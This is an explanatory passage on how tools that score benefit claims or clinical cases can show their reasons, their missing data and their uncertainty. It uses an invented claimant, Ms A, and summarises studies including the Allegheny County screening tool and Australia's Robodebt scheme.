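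Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested whether lists of this kind help professionals. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation, and one recommendation in three was deliberately wrong. Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with an empty one (that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes), with four features of the patient's history that had contributed, or with rules of thumb such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Experts had rated each drug for each patient, with 1 for the best choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 0 for the worst. Clinicians without advice averaged 0.357, and with advice they scored:

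| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Of these eight averages, only the 0.262 differed significantly from 0.357. The gap between 0.262 and the 0.298 for unexplained wrong advice could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that a list of features makes wrong advice more persuasive. But clinicians given wrong advice scored no better when they had the list. Clinicians also gained little from good advice. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, while clinicians who could see its recommendations scored 0.356. The researchers had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn when to trust the advice.

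### Links to source records

An attribution is more useful when each line links to the record behind it. Adding these links involves no approximation, since the system only has to keep track of where each input came from. When Ms A's caseworker clicks on the bank payments, the September statement opens. It shows several small payments from customers and one of £600 from somebody with Ms A's surname. That could be a loan from a relative or wages from a family business. The statement doesn't show which, but the caseworker can now phone Ms A and ask about it.

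The workers in Allegheny County wanted this kind of detail. Kawakami and colleagues showed one of them a sketch that gave "this is the mother's fourth referral" as a reason for a high score, and the worker asked what was in the reports. Four referrals could be four people reporting the same incident, or neighbours reporting each other in a feud, and the worker believed such reports raise the score regardless. All seven workers who saw the sketch said its usefulness would depend on how much detail it gave.

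Links can mislead by being correct. Suppose the caseworker opens all six records and finds that Ms A did receive the money, did move twice and did reply late. She has verified everything on the screen and still doesn't know whether the office is overpaying her. The links also lead only to records the tool used, so however many she opens, she will not come across an invoice. (An AI-written summary with citations adds the danger that the cited record does not support the sentence.)

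### What would change the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. A program finds one by searching for a small change that moves the case across the threshold. The caseworker already knew from the notice that Ms A's claim was just over the threshold. She also learns from the explanation that if Ms A had received £50 less in September, the gap would have been £650, the score 69 and the label amber.

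More than one such change is usually possible, and the program selects which to display. Ms A would also have been amber if she had answered the letter on time (66) or worked for an employer (59). A caseworker who sees only the late reply may think the case is about a disorganised claimant. The problem with the £50 version is that it sounds like advice. A claimant who followed it by keeping £50 out of the bank would change her score but not what the office owes her.

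Letting the operator choose the change is more useful. A call screener in Allegheny County suggested letting workers remove details from a case and see the resulting score, and all eight workers who saw a sketch of this expected it to help them. For example, procedure required them to include relatives who were no longer in the child's life, even dead ones, and they believed that this distorted the score. One supervisor wanted to discount a father's imprisonment ten years earlier because he was now leading a productive life.

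Ms A's caseworker could remove the £600 payment. The gap would shrink to £100, which is worth four points, and the score would fall to 47. The recommendation would therefore change if the payment was a loan and the office's rules do not count loans as earnings, so the phone call is worth making. Caseworkers could abuse this by removing items until they get the colour they want. Two of the screeners suggested that supervisors should see both the original and adjusted scores.

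### Similar past cases

A tool can also show the past cases most similar to this one and their outcomes. It plots each case as a point based on its inputs, then finds the nearest points. For Ms A, it might return three self-employed claimants with similar bank payments, two of whom the office had overpaid.

If the caseworker can open the cases, she can check how similar they are to Ms A's. She might find that both overpaid claimants had hidden a second job, while nothing in Ms A's file points to one. Without such details, the fact that two of the three claimants were overpaid means very little. Half of all red claims involve an overpayment, so three red claims chosen at random would have a 50 percent chance of including at least two. The cases are also neighbours only by the tool's own measure. If the tool has no information about where a payment came from, it can't find other claimants who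 borrowed from their families.

Of nine Allegheny County workers whom Kawakami and colleagues asked, six thought that similar cases would be at least somewhat useful, two did not and one was unsure. Those in favour thought similar cases could make decisions more consistent between colleagues and easier to justify. One supervisor rejected the idea: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Others feared that past bias would be passed on to new decisions. This is a real risk wherever the recorded outcome was itself a staff decision, like the refusals in the Home Office's visa data.

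### Highlighted image regions

When the input is an image, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. In principle, a doctor can use it to check whether a diagnosis of pneumonia was based on the lungs or on something irrelevant.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, test results and symptoms. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also got heat maps.

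One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heat maps, which highlights areas outside the lungs and features that reveal age, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

Clinicians without AI were right 73.0 percent of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The maps' improvement of about two points with the biased models was not statistically significant, and the margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The maps may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not restore the accuracy lost to the biased models. Jabbour's explanation is that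 clinicians have to understand what a heat map is meant to convey before it can help them.

Even a clinician who spots the flaw learns only to ignore the advice and must still make the diagnosis. Colour over the lungs on a heat map shows only that the model used the lungs, and the model may have misread them.

A tool that read a scan of Ms A's bank statement could produce the same kind of map as an X-ray tool. Colour over the £600 payment would help the caseworker as a link would. If the colour were over the bank's logo instead, the caseworker would have good reason to distrust the score, but not to conclude that the claim was correct.

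### Newer experiments on explained advice

These clinical experiments used simulated recommendations or deliberately flawed models, and the later one ended in January 2023. Newer work gives no reason to think explanations protect people from wrong advice, and some of it suggests they do harm. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with money at stake. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

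On those figures, explanations would improve decisions overall only if the advice was right more than about 52 percent of the time. Many diagnostic tools would easily exceed that. The red label in Ms A's office is right 50 percent of the time, so if the effects found in medical students also held for caseworkers, which they may not, explaining every red label would not improve decisions overall. It would lead to better decisions when the tool was right and worse ones when it was wrong, as it would be for people like Ms A if her claim is correct.

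*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, September 2026) reports a study in which researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington studied 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. Evaluators who received explanations with the AI's advice made worse decisions than those who received the advice alone. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology firm Okoone, a bare pass-or-reject recommendation brought evaluators closer to the verdicts of four experts, but adding an AI-written explanation cancelled that gain. The effect was strongest for rejections. Evaluators let through fewer poor proposals but turned down substantially more good ones. The experts' verdicts are also opinions, but the finding is still relevant to a benefits office, because a suspension is a rejection too and a fluent paragraph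 of reasons may make it easier to approve.

The studies disagree on whether an explanation makes wrong advice more harmful. In the X-ray experiment, explanations made no clear difference, but the medical students did worse with them. None of these experiments tested explanations linked to records an operator could open, so they provide little evidence about the form that looks most promising for Ms A's caseworker.

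### The effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that one reason so many explanations fail is that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of being right, and often accept it because checking would take about as long as doing the task themselves. They tested this with mazes in a series of online experiments with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system picked the right one 80 percent of the time. In some conditions the screen also showed a route to the exit the system had picked, and whenever the system was wrong, the route went through a wall.

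In small and medium-sized mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with a highlighted route as without one. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, they accepted clearly fewer wrong answers with the route, because following a coloured line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, although they contained the same information as the line. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer instead of one cent.

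This fits Fok and Weld's argument well, and their review cites the maze study as support. The psychiatrists' results fit too, since four features of a patient's history do not show whether a drug is the right one. The X-ray experiment is harder to fit. A coloured patch outside the lungs takes a second to see, so an account based on effort alone would predict that clinicians caught the mistake. The likely explanation is that the patch was easy to see but hard to interpret. Anyone who knows what a maze is can tell that a route through a wall is wrong, but a clinician has to know how the model works to understand why colour on a collarbone matters.

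People may also avoid explanations for reasons other than effort. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real loans of $10,000. They were not working loan officers, and the experiment's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, states that it would run on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants chose between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by the AI system and the other high risk. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 percent chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation when one was available. Participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were more eager to see the ratings and more likely to skip the explanations. In one condition that drew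 attention to fairness, the gap was about 10 percentage points. It almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced race and gender. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because participants who learned that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override it, and overriding it could cost them money.

A benefits office that rewards staff for overpayments prevented, or for cases closed, might give them a similar reason not to look.

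Chan's second experiment is closer to Ms A's situation. Participants assessed a loan that the system had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and stated what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, the label was unreliable. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6 percent, and it rose only when the researchers took them through the logic. A caseworker who already knows that Ms A's sister lent her £600 could make the same mistake, thinking she knows enough before she has found out that the £600 accounts for 24 of the 71 points.

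Encouraging staff to evaluate AI recommendations critically, instead of accepting them, may help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers who received this encouragement made more accurate and fairer decisions.

### Evidence for and against each option

All the forms so far begin with a recommendation and then explain it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes dropping the recommendation. In what he calls evaluative AI, the operator considers the possible answers and the tool supplies evidence for and against each one. This would suit how a caseworker might already think about Ms A, with "we are overpaying her" and "her claim is correct" as rival accounts of the same file.

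One way to produce the evidence is to calculate its weight, which depends on how much more common a fact is under one account than under the other:

weight of evidence = log (share of overpaid claims with this fact ÷ share of correct claims with this fact)

A positive weight favours overpayment, a negative one favours a correct claim, and zero favours neither. Suppose that 30 in every 100 overpaid claims have a bank gap as large as Ms A's, compared with 3 in every 100 correct ones. The ratio is 10, so the gap counts towards overpayment. Suppose also that 60 in 100 overpaid claimants have no earlier overpayments, compared with 90 in 100 claimants whose claims are correct. That ratio is two-thirds, so Ms A's clean record counts in her favour. The caseworker now sees that record presented as evidence, whereas the attribution showed it only as a −2 at the bottom of a list.

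The base rate still matters, because even a fact that is ten times as common among overpaid claims can appear mostly in correct ones. If 200 claims were overpaid and 9,800 were correct, such a fact might apply to 60 of the overpaid claims and 294 of the correct ones, so about five out of six people it applied to would be receiving the right amount. The caseworker also cannot simply add up the weights, because facts that tend to occur together, such as self-employment and a bank gap, would partly count twice.

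*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach, which gives people evidence for and against each hypothesis, against two others in experiments with human participants. One gave a recommendation, and the other gave an explanation without a recommendation. Participants who received the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI system than either of the other groups. They were also slightly more likely than those given a recommendation to reject the system when it was right. That is acceptable in an office where a wrong suspension does more harm than an unnecessary letter, though it might not be in an emergency room. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same method to images of skin cancer, so users can see the evidence for and against different diagnoses.

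The approach demands more thought from the operator, so decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes. The paper recommends the approach for serious decisions where there is time to explore the options. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. The invented office could not weigh two accounts of each of its 10,000 claims, but it has only 150 reds a year, about three a week, and each could stop somebody's income.

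## Finding missing, outdated and wrong data

The largest item in Ms A's score is the 28 points for the difference between her bank payments and her earnings. It assumes that she earned £900 in September, though she never told anyone that she did. For employees, the invented office gets each month's earnings from a payroll feed sent in by employers. Self-employed people have no such feed, so the tool inserted an average from Ms A's April claim form, where she had put her earnings for the previous year at £10,800, or £900 a month.

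Suppose the office bases self-employed people's benefits on their earnings over a whole year, so one good month doesn't mean an overpayment. The average is then correct for working out Ms A's benefit, but it shouldn't be compared with September's bank statement. A caseworker who opened the claim form would find nothing wrong with it.

### How data go missing

A caseworker who doubts a figure has to work out how the gap arose before she can fill it. Sometimes nobody collected the information. Ms A may well keep monthly accounts, for example, but her office does not ask for them. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes hospital software that calculated a patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The software ran when the patient was already under anaesthetic, so the doctor could no longer fill in anything missing from the record.

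In other cases the information exists but the tool can't access it. If Ms A rang last week to explain the £600 from someone with her surname, a colleague may have noted her explanation in a phone log that isn't linked to the tool. A caseworker who knows about the log can fill this gap in a minute.

Outdated data are harder to notice than missing data because an old value often fills the field. *Dynamic survival prediction of end-stage kidney disease using random survival forests* presents a model that, when tested, filled each gap with the patient's most recent earlier result. Doctors often do the same, which is sensible for a measurement that changes slowly but risky for one that can change overnight.

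Staff also won't see a blank when the tool has matched a record to the wrong person. If it had attached another claimant's change of address to Ms A's file, the screen would still show three addresses. Even accurate information can mislead if somebody recorded it for another purpose, as with Ms A's yearly earnings.

Finally, a blank can mean that nothing happened. Ms A's empty overpayment history may mean that the office has never overpaid her, or that her records from another office did not transfer. These possibilities call for different responses, but staff cannot tell which applies if the screen shows "none" for both.

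### What software does with a blank

Developers decide in advance what a tool will do when a value is missing, and operators seldom learn what they decided. Ms A's score depends heavily on it. Her other inputs come to 43 points, and the comparison with her bank payments, at a point per £25, adds the rest. The invented office's supplier could have handled the missing September figure in any of these ways:

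| Treatment of the missing earnings | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Count the blank as zero | 100 (the maximum) | Red |
| Insert Ms A's average for last year, £900 | 71 | Red |
| Insert an average for all claimants, say £1,200 | 59 | Amber |
| Add a fixed 15 points for having no record | 58 | Amber |
| Leave out the comparison | 43 | Amber |
| Drop the case | None | None |

Ms A's circumstances are the same in every row. Nothing on the caseworker's screen would tell her which row she was in.

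A missing value can be informative, so the fixed 15 points may be less arbitrary than they look. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, a plan for a model that forecasts blood clots, notes that doctors are more likely to order a laboratory test when they suspect an abnormal result. A missing test is therefore weak evidence that the patient seemed well. The developers planned to replace missing measurements with the median and to give non-numerical data a separate "missing/unknown" category. But what a missing value means depends on staff habits. If a hospital began testing everyone, a missing result might mean only that the laboratory was busy.

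Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate so that the model can run. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* recommends estimating the value from other information about the same patient rather than leaving the input out or using an overall average. This takes more work, and the blood clot developers note that a more elaborate method would probably require running extra models live alongside the main one.

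A filled-in value also affects any explanation the tool gives. *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values (2023)* examines advice on how a person could get a different result, and finds that filling a blank with the population average can produce advice far from what the true values call for. Some models built from decision trees accept blanks without filling them in, but the advice based on them still changed a good deal when a value was missing. Ms A's caseworker read earlier that £50 less in the bank would have turned the claim amber, but that was true only if Ms A earned £900 in September.

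### When imputation is safe

How far anyone can trust an estimate of a missing value depends on why the value is missing. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* sets out the three classes that statisticians use. Values are "missing completely at random" when the reason has nothing to do with the patient, such as a dropped test tube. They are "missing at random", which is a confusing name, when other recorded facts explain the gap. For example, younger people may be less likely to have a blood pressure reading. The average of the recorded readings would then be too high for them, but an estimate that allows for age can work.

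Values are "missing not at random" when the chance that they are missing depends on what they would have been. For example, people with high blood pressure may miss a doctor's appointment because of headaches, which would make the recorded readings a poor guide to the missing ones. In practice, values are rarely missing completely at random.

Ms A's monthly earnings are missing because she is self-employed. The office knows this, so it could at least base its estimate on the earnings of other self-employed people. That estimate would also be unreliable if most of the people who sent in accounts had nothing to hide.

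An estimate that is right on average for self-employed claimants can still be wrong by hundreds of pounds for Ms A in September.

### Rerunning the score

The caseworker may not be able to get the true figure today, but she can find out whether it matters. The procedure is to change the missing value and run the score again:

1. List every input that the tool estimated, carried forward from an earlier date or counted as zero.
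2. For each one, write down the lowest and highest values that are plausible for this person, and the reason for choosing them.
3. Rerun the score across that range and leave the other inputs alone. If several values are missing, rerun combinations of them too, because two small changes can cross a threshold together.
4. Report whether the recommended action changes, and at what value.

Suppose the file on Ms A's earlier claims contains monthly earnings for past autumns, which ranged from £825 to £1,475. The reruns give:

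| September earnings | Excess in the bank | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| £825 (lowest plausible) | £775 | 74 | Suspend payment |
| £900 (the tool's average) | £700 | 71 | Suspend payment |
| £925 | £675 | 70 | Suspend payment |
| £950 | £650 | 69 | Ask for documents |
| £1,375 (from her accounts) | £225 | 52 | Ask for documents |
| £1,475 (highest plausible) | £125 | 48 | Ask for documents |

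Depending on the missing figure, the score ranges from 48 to 74, so that figure alone can move the claim across the red threshold of 70. The claim is red only if the figure falls in the lowest £100 of its £650 range. The caseworker therefore knows, before seeing any new documents, that the recommendation to suspend depends on a figure nobody checked.

Ms A then sends her accounts. They show £1,375 for September, made up of £1,000 that customers paid into the bank and £375 in cash. The score drops to 52. Ms A wrote the accounts herself, so the caseworker should compare them with some invoices. The accounts also don't explain the £600, but an amber label recommends asking about that anyway.

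The range in the second step is the weak point of the procedure. If the caseworker tried every income from nothing to £5,000, almost any claim would change colour, while a range of £890 to £910 would make Ms A's red look reliable. The caseworker should settle the range before seeing the new scores. An office could also write down standard ranges for common gaps, and the software could then do the reruns automatically.

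Some medical models already produce something similar. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* covers patients in hospital with COVID-19. Its developers fill in each missing value five times with different random draws, and propose showing doctors the resulting range of probabilities along with the average. For a caseworker, a range is most useful when it comes with the corresponding action. If she sees only "between 48 and 74", she has to remember where the threshold is.

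### False zeros in Allegheny County

A rerun helps only if the software detects that data is missing. In Allegheny County, a fault in the child protection tool produced zeros that looked like ordinary data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how call workers handled wrong scores.

The county introduced the tool in August 2016. To calculate a score from 1 to 20, the software searched public databases for the family's history. Some of these searches wrongly returned zero, so a family with a history could be scored as if it had none. When the researchers later recalculated the scores, most were equal or close to those the workers had seen, but some were far off. Some other inputs differed because information about the adults in a case, such as who the suspected perpetrator is, can change as the case develops.

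Workers were much more likely to send a case for investigation when its displayed score was too low. Among cases displayed at 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low for a case that belonged in the highest group, they were about as likely to send it for investigation as if the score had been right.

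Workers corrected scores that were too high less well than scores that were too low. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases with this label and 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. Below the top of the scale, scores that were too high made little visible difference to how often workers investigated.

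These figures don't show whether workers noticed a false zero or had already made up their minds. The workers had heard the call, and could look up the family in the same databases that the tool had searched wrongly. A worker who heard an alarming report might have investigated whatever the score was. Still, workers don't seem to have ignored the tool altogether, because the investigation rate for cases that belonged in the highest group rose from 58 to 71 percent after it arrived.

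The "correct" score is also only the model's forecast with the right inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for evidence outside the model in what happened after investigations. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests the extra investigations were worthwhile, but the decision to open a case is also a staff judgement, and the comparison leaves out families whom nobody investigated.

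The researchers think that the workers' access to the original records and their experience of making these decisions before the tool existed both contributed to the result. They ask whether staff who start with the tool would do as well. They are also unsure whether the screen should have displayed the inputs. Workers might have noticed when it showed a history of zero for a family they knew, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. A display could reduce the risk of misplaced trust by distinguishing "searched and found none" from "search returned nothing" and linking to the database in both cases.

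### Robodebt

Ms A's benefit depends on a year's earnings. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, but the government's Robodebt scheme used an average. The scheme did simple arithmetic, without machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began and worked.

According to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with what people had declared while on benefit. It then required people whose figures differed to explain the discrepancy online. If someone did not respond, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Where the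 average was more than the person could earn before losing benefit, DHS treated the fortnight as overpaid and demanded the money back.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefit for the other half. The system would spread the earnings evenly over all 26 fortnights, so it would count A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing. Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for six months before claiming a student benefit. She brought one of the court cases that ended the practice.

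Few people on benefits had earnings steady enough for averaging to be accurate. Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the commission, reports in Austaxpolicy that among recipients with an income, it was stable throughout the year for under 3 percent of those on youth payments, about 5 percent on the main unemployment benefit and no more than 10 percent on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80 percent had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

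DHS also used the average when recipients did not reply. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes recipients as having to rebut an inference that they had under-reported their income. Many never had the chance, because DHS wrote to addresses that could be years out of date. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. The software also sometimes failed to match employers' names and counted the same earnings twice.

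The comparison with tax data was reasonable in itself. DHS had made it for years, and compliance officers had followed up about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, obtained details from the employer. The Canberra Times reported that Ms Taylor, a former compliance officer, told the commission the older system had used averaging sparingly. Under Robodebt, DHS sent 20,000 notifications a week, tried to keep its staff out of the process, and treated a discrepancy as proof of a debt rather than a good reason to ask a question.

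The ministers who approved the scheme did not see the imputation either. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing it.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, concluded that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings were steady. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports that the government later agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, subject to court approval. The commission's 57 recommendations included better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a process for managers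 to review and respond to those reports.

### Telling the operator about a gap

The simplest display is a completeness percentage. Ms A's tool has six inputs and lacks a true value for one, so her claim is 83 percent complete. It would also be 83 percent complete if only her overpayment history were missing. But having no earlier overpayments takes only two points off her score, and her claim would still be red without that deduction. The percentage gives the two gaps equal weight, although only one could change what the caseworker does. A tool that counts every filled box would miss the gap in Ms A's claim and show it as 100 percent complete.

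A list of missing items is better because the caseworker then knows what to look for. Under US guidance on clinical software, missing inputs should also be visible. *Visualization of missing data (2024)*, a survey of research on charts and other displays, describes an early experiment in which participants preferred a display that gave the reason for each missing value. Another experiment compared a display that gave only the number of missing values with one that showed an estimate of each value, with an error bar for its uncertainty. People who saw the estimates thought more about the quality of the data and made more consistent decisions. They also felt more confident, but people can be consistent and confident about a wrong answer.

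A list can also include facts that the tool never had. In an online experiment, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) told people about relevant information that the model didn't have (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*). The effect could vary with how much people already knew about the subject. An experienced caseworker may not need a reminder that the tool has no access to invoices, and a new one may not know what to do with it.

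For Ms A, the most useful display would report the result of the rerun:

> We have no September earnings for Ms A, so the tool used £900, her monthly average for last year. The missing figure could change the recommendation, because the claim is red if she earned £925 or less and amber if she earned more. Her September accounts or invoices would show how much she earned.

The caseworker can act on this in the time she has. But the notice works only if someone has chosen a plausible range, and it covers only gaps the software can detect, so it would not have flagged Allegheny County's zeros.

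A tool can also withhold a score. Allegheny County's tool displayed one only when it had enough information, which it did for 92.5 percent of reports. Withholding makes sense when an essential input is missing and nobody can name a plausible range for it. This prevents staff from following a score based on little information, but they then have to decide without the tool, so the office needs a rule for such cases. Paying every unscored claim unchecked would let people avoid scrutiny by leaving boxes blank, while suspending them all would punish people for having sparse records. In Ms A's office, a tool that scored only people with a payroll feed would leave every self-employed claimant unscored.

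Warnings take time to read, and staff who see too many may stop reading them. Suppose 3,000 of the invented office's 10,000 claims have at least one gap, but only 120 of those gaps could change the recommended action. If the tool warned about every gap, 24 in 25 warnings would make no difference, and Ms A's caseworker would have learned to click past them before she opened the claim. She would see warnings rarely enough to take them seriously if the tool showed them only for the 120.

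Showing only selected warnings can also mislead staff, because they may read something into the absence of one. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making (2026)* analyses this using a mathematical model in which an algorithm chooses which facts about a case to show. Simple ways of choosing work almost as well as the best possible ones if people take each fact at face value. If people also interpret why the algorithm showed them a fact, the best methods become more complicated and may confuse anyone who does not think that way. The model was not tested on caseworkers, but an office can guard against the misreading by telling staff how it selects warnings. A claim with no notice could carry the line "No known gap would change this recommendation", with the full list of gaps one click away. "Data complete" would be false for most of the other 2,880 claims.

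## Showing how uncertain a recommendation is

Ms A's score could have been anywhere from 48 to 74 until her accounts supplied the one missing figure. Other kinds of uncertainty remain even when a file is complete. Software often reports all of them as a single number, such as "confidence: 50 percent", which doesn't help a caseworker decide what to do next because it doesn't show whether a phone call could resolve the doubt.

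### Four kinds of uncertainty

Two claims with identical inputs can turn out differently. Researchers call this element of chance aleatoric uncertainty. Collecting more past cases does not reduce it, but adding relevant facts about each case can, as Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing the Unknown*. This helps a caseworker, because much of what looks like chance is information that the tool lacks. Ms A's invoices and an explanation of the £600 could settle whether the office is overpaying her, but no enquiry could settle a forecast about a child's next two years.

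Uncertainty can also come from having too few past cases. Only 12 of the invented office's 150 red claims last year came from self-employed people, so the office has little experience of how often red is right for someone like Ms A. This is a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits in what the model has learned or its developers know. More past cases would reduce it, but more inputs generally increase it, according to Holstein and colleagues, so a supplier who adds inputs to deal with chance may make this uncertainty worse. Nothing Ms A says on the phone will add to the office's past cases. Her caseworker can only get around the problem by deciding the claim on documents, while a manager could reduce it for future claimants by having staff investigate more self-employed claims.

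A case can also be unlike anything in the training data. For example, Ms A may sell through a website that pays out her takings every three months, and no claimant was paid this way when the supplier built the tool. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, which draws on interviews with clinicians, describes AI tools as brittle because their performance can fall rapidly at the edge of what they were built for. Clinicians know roughly how often a laboratory test gives a false result and for which patients, but the features that affect the accuracy of an AI prediction may be more complex and are often unknown. An enquiry can reveal that a case is unusual, but it can't make the score more reliable.

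Finally, the recorded outcome may not measure what matters, as with the arrests that Durham's HART counted as offences. The invented office records a claim as overpaid whether the office lost £5 through its own mistake or paid someone for a year on undeclared wages. The 75 overpaid claims therefore don't show how many claimants deserved a suspension. Ms A can't help with this, but a colleague who knows how the office records overpayments could. Some doubts of this kind can't be expressed as a number. Real World Data Science's *Beyond Quantification* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who suspects that a patient is suffering domestic abuse, and whose uncertainty concerns interpretation, ethics and judgement as well as missing data.

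Researchers usually work with only the aleatoric and epistemic categories, and ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions of the two contradict each other. Whichever definitions researchers use, a caseworker needs to know whether an enquiry would help and whom to ask, and a single confidence figure doesn't show either. Her screen could show "50 percent" because the office had overpaid half of many similar claims, or because the model had no similar claims to go on.

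### Two figures for the same claim

Go back to the moment before Ms A's accounts arrived, when her claim was still red. Her caseworker could have read either of these invented statements:

- Last year we were overpaying 75 of 150 red claims (50 percent, interval about 42 to 58 percent).
- Last year we were overpaying 3 of 12 red claims from self-employed people (25 percent, interval about 9 to 53 percent).

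The intervals allow for the luck of which claims happened to come in last year. They are 95 percent intervals, which means that if the office could repeat the year many times under the same conditions, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the underlying rate. One common formula, the Wilson interval, uses the number of claims *n*, the share overpaid *p*, and *z* = 1.96:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

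The second statement describes people more like Ms A. Self-employment alone added 12 points to her score, and the tool's use of a yearly average could push other self-employed people over the threshold in the same way. This is a good reason to expect red to be wrong more often for them.

The 25 percent rate is still weaker evidence, because it comes from only 12 claims. One more overpayment among them would have raised the rate to 33 percent, while one more among the 150 would have raised that group's rate by less than a percentage point. Even if red were right half the time for self-employed people, a group of 12 would contain three or fewer overpayments about 7 percent of the time, so the office can't rule out chance as the reason for the low rate.

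Narrowing the group further increases the uncertainty. Ms A has also moved home twice in two years. If only two of last year's red claims came from self-employed people who had done the same, and the office had overpaid one of them, the interval would run from about 9 to 91 percent. The caseworker would learn almost nothing from this figure, even though it was based on people very like Ms A.

An analyst can combine the two statements by treating the overall rate as a number of extra claims. Adding 20 imaginary claims, half of them overpaid, to the 12 real ones gives 13 overpaid out of 32, or 41 percent. Adding 100 gives 53 out of 112, or 47 percent. The choice between 20 and 100 is a judgement about how similar self-employed people are to everyone else, so the analyst should make it before looking at the result.

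The caseworker may not need to choose between the statements for this decision. If the office suspended payment only when an overpayment was at least 60 percent likely, both intervals would fall below that threshold, and she should ask for documents either way. But neither interval is a range for Ms A herself, and neither accounts for errors in the recorded outcomes or a change in the rules since last year.

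### Ways of displaying uncertainty

The same information about Ms A could reach the caseworker in several forms:

| Format | What the caseworker would see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 50% of red claims are overpaid |
| "x in 100" | Of 100 red claims, about 50 are overpaid |
| Interval | Between 42% and 58% of red claims are overpaid |
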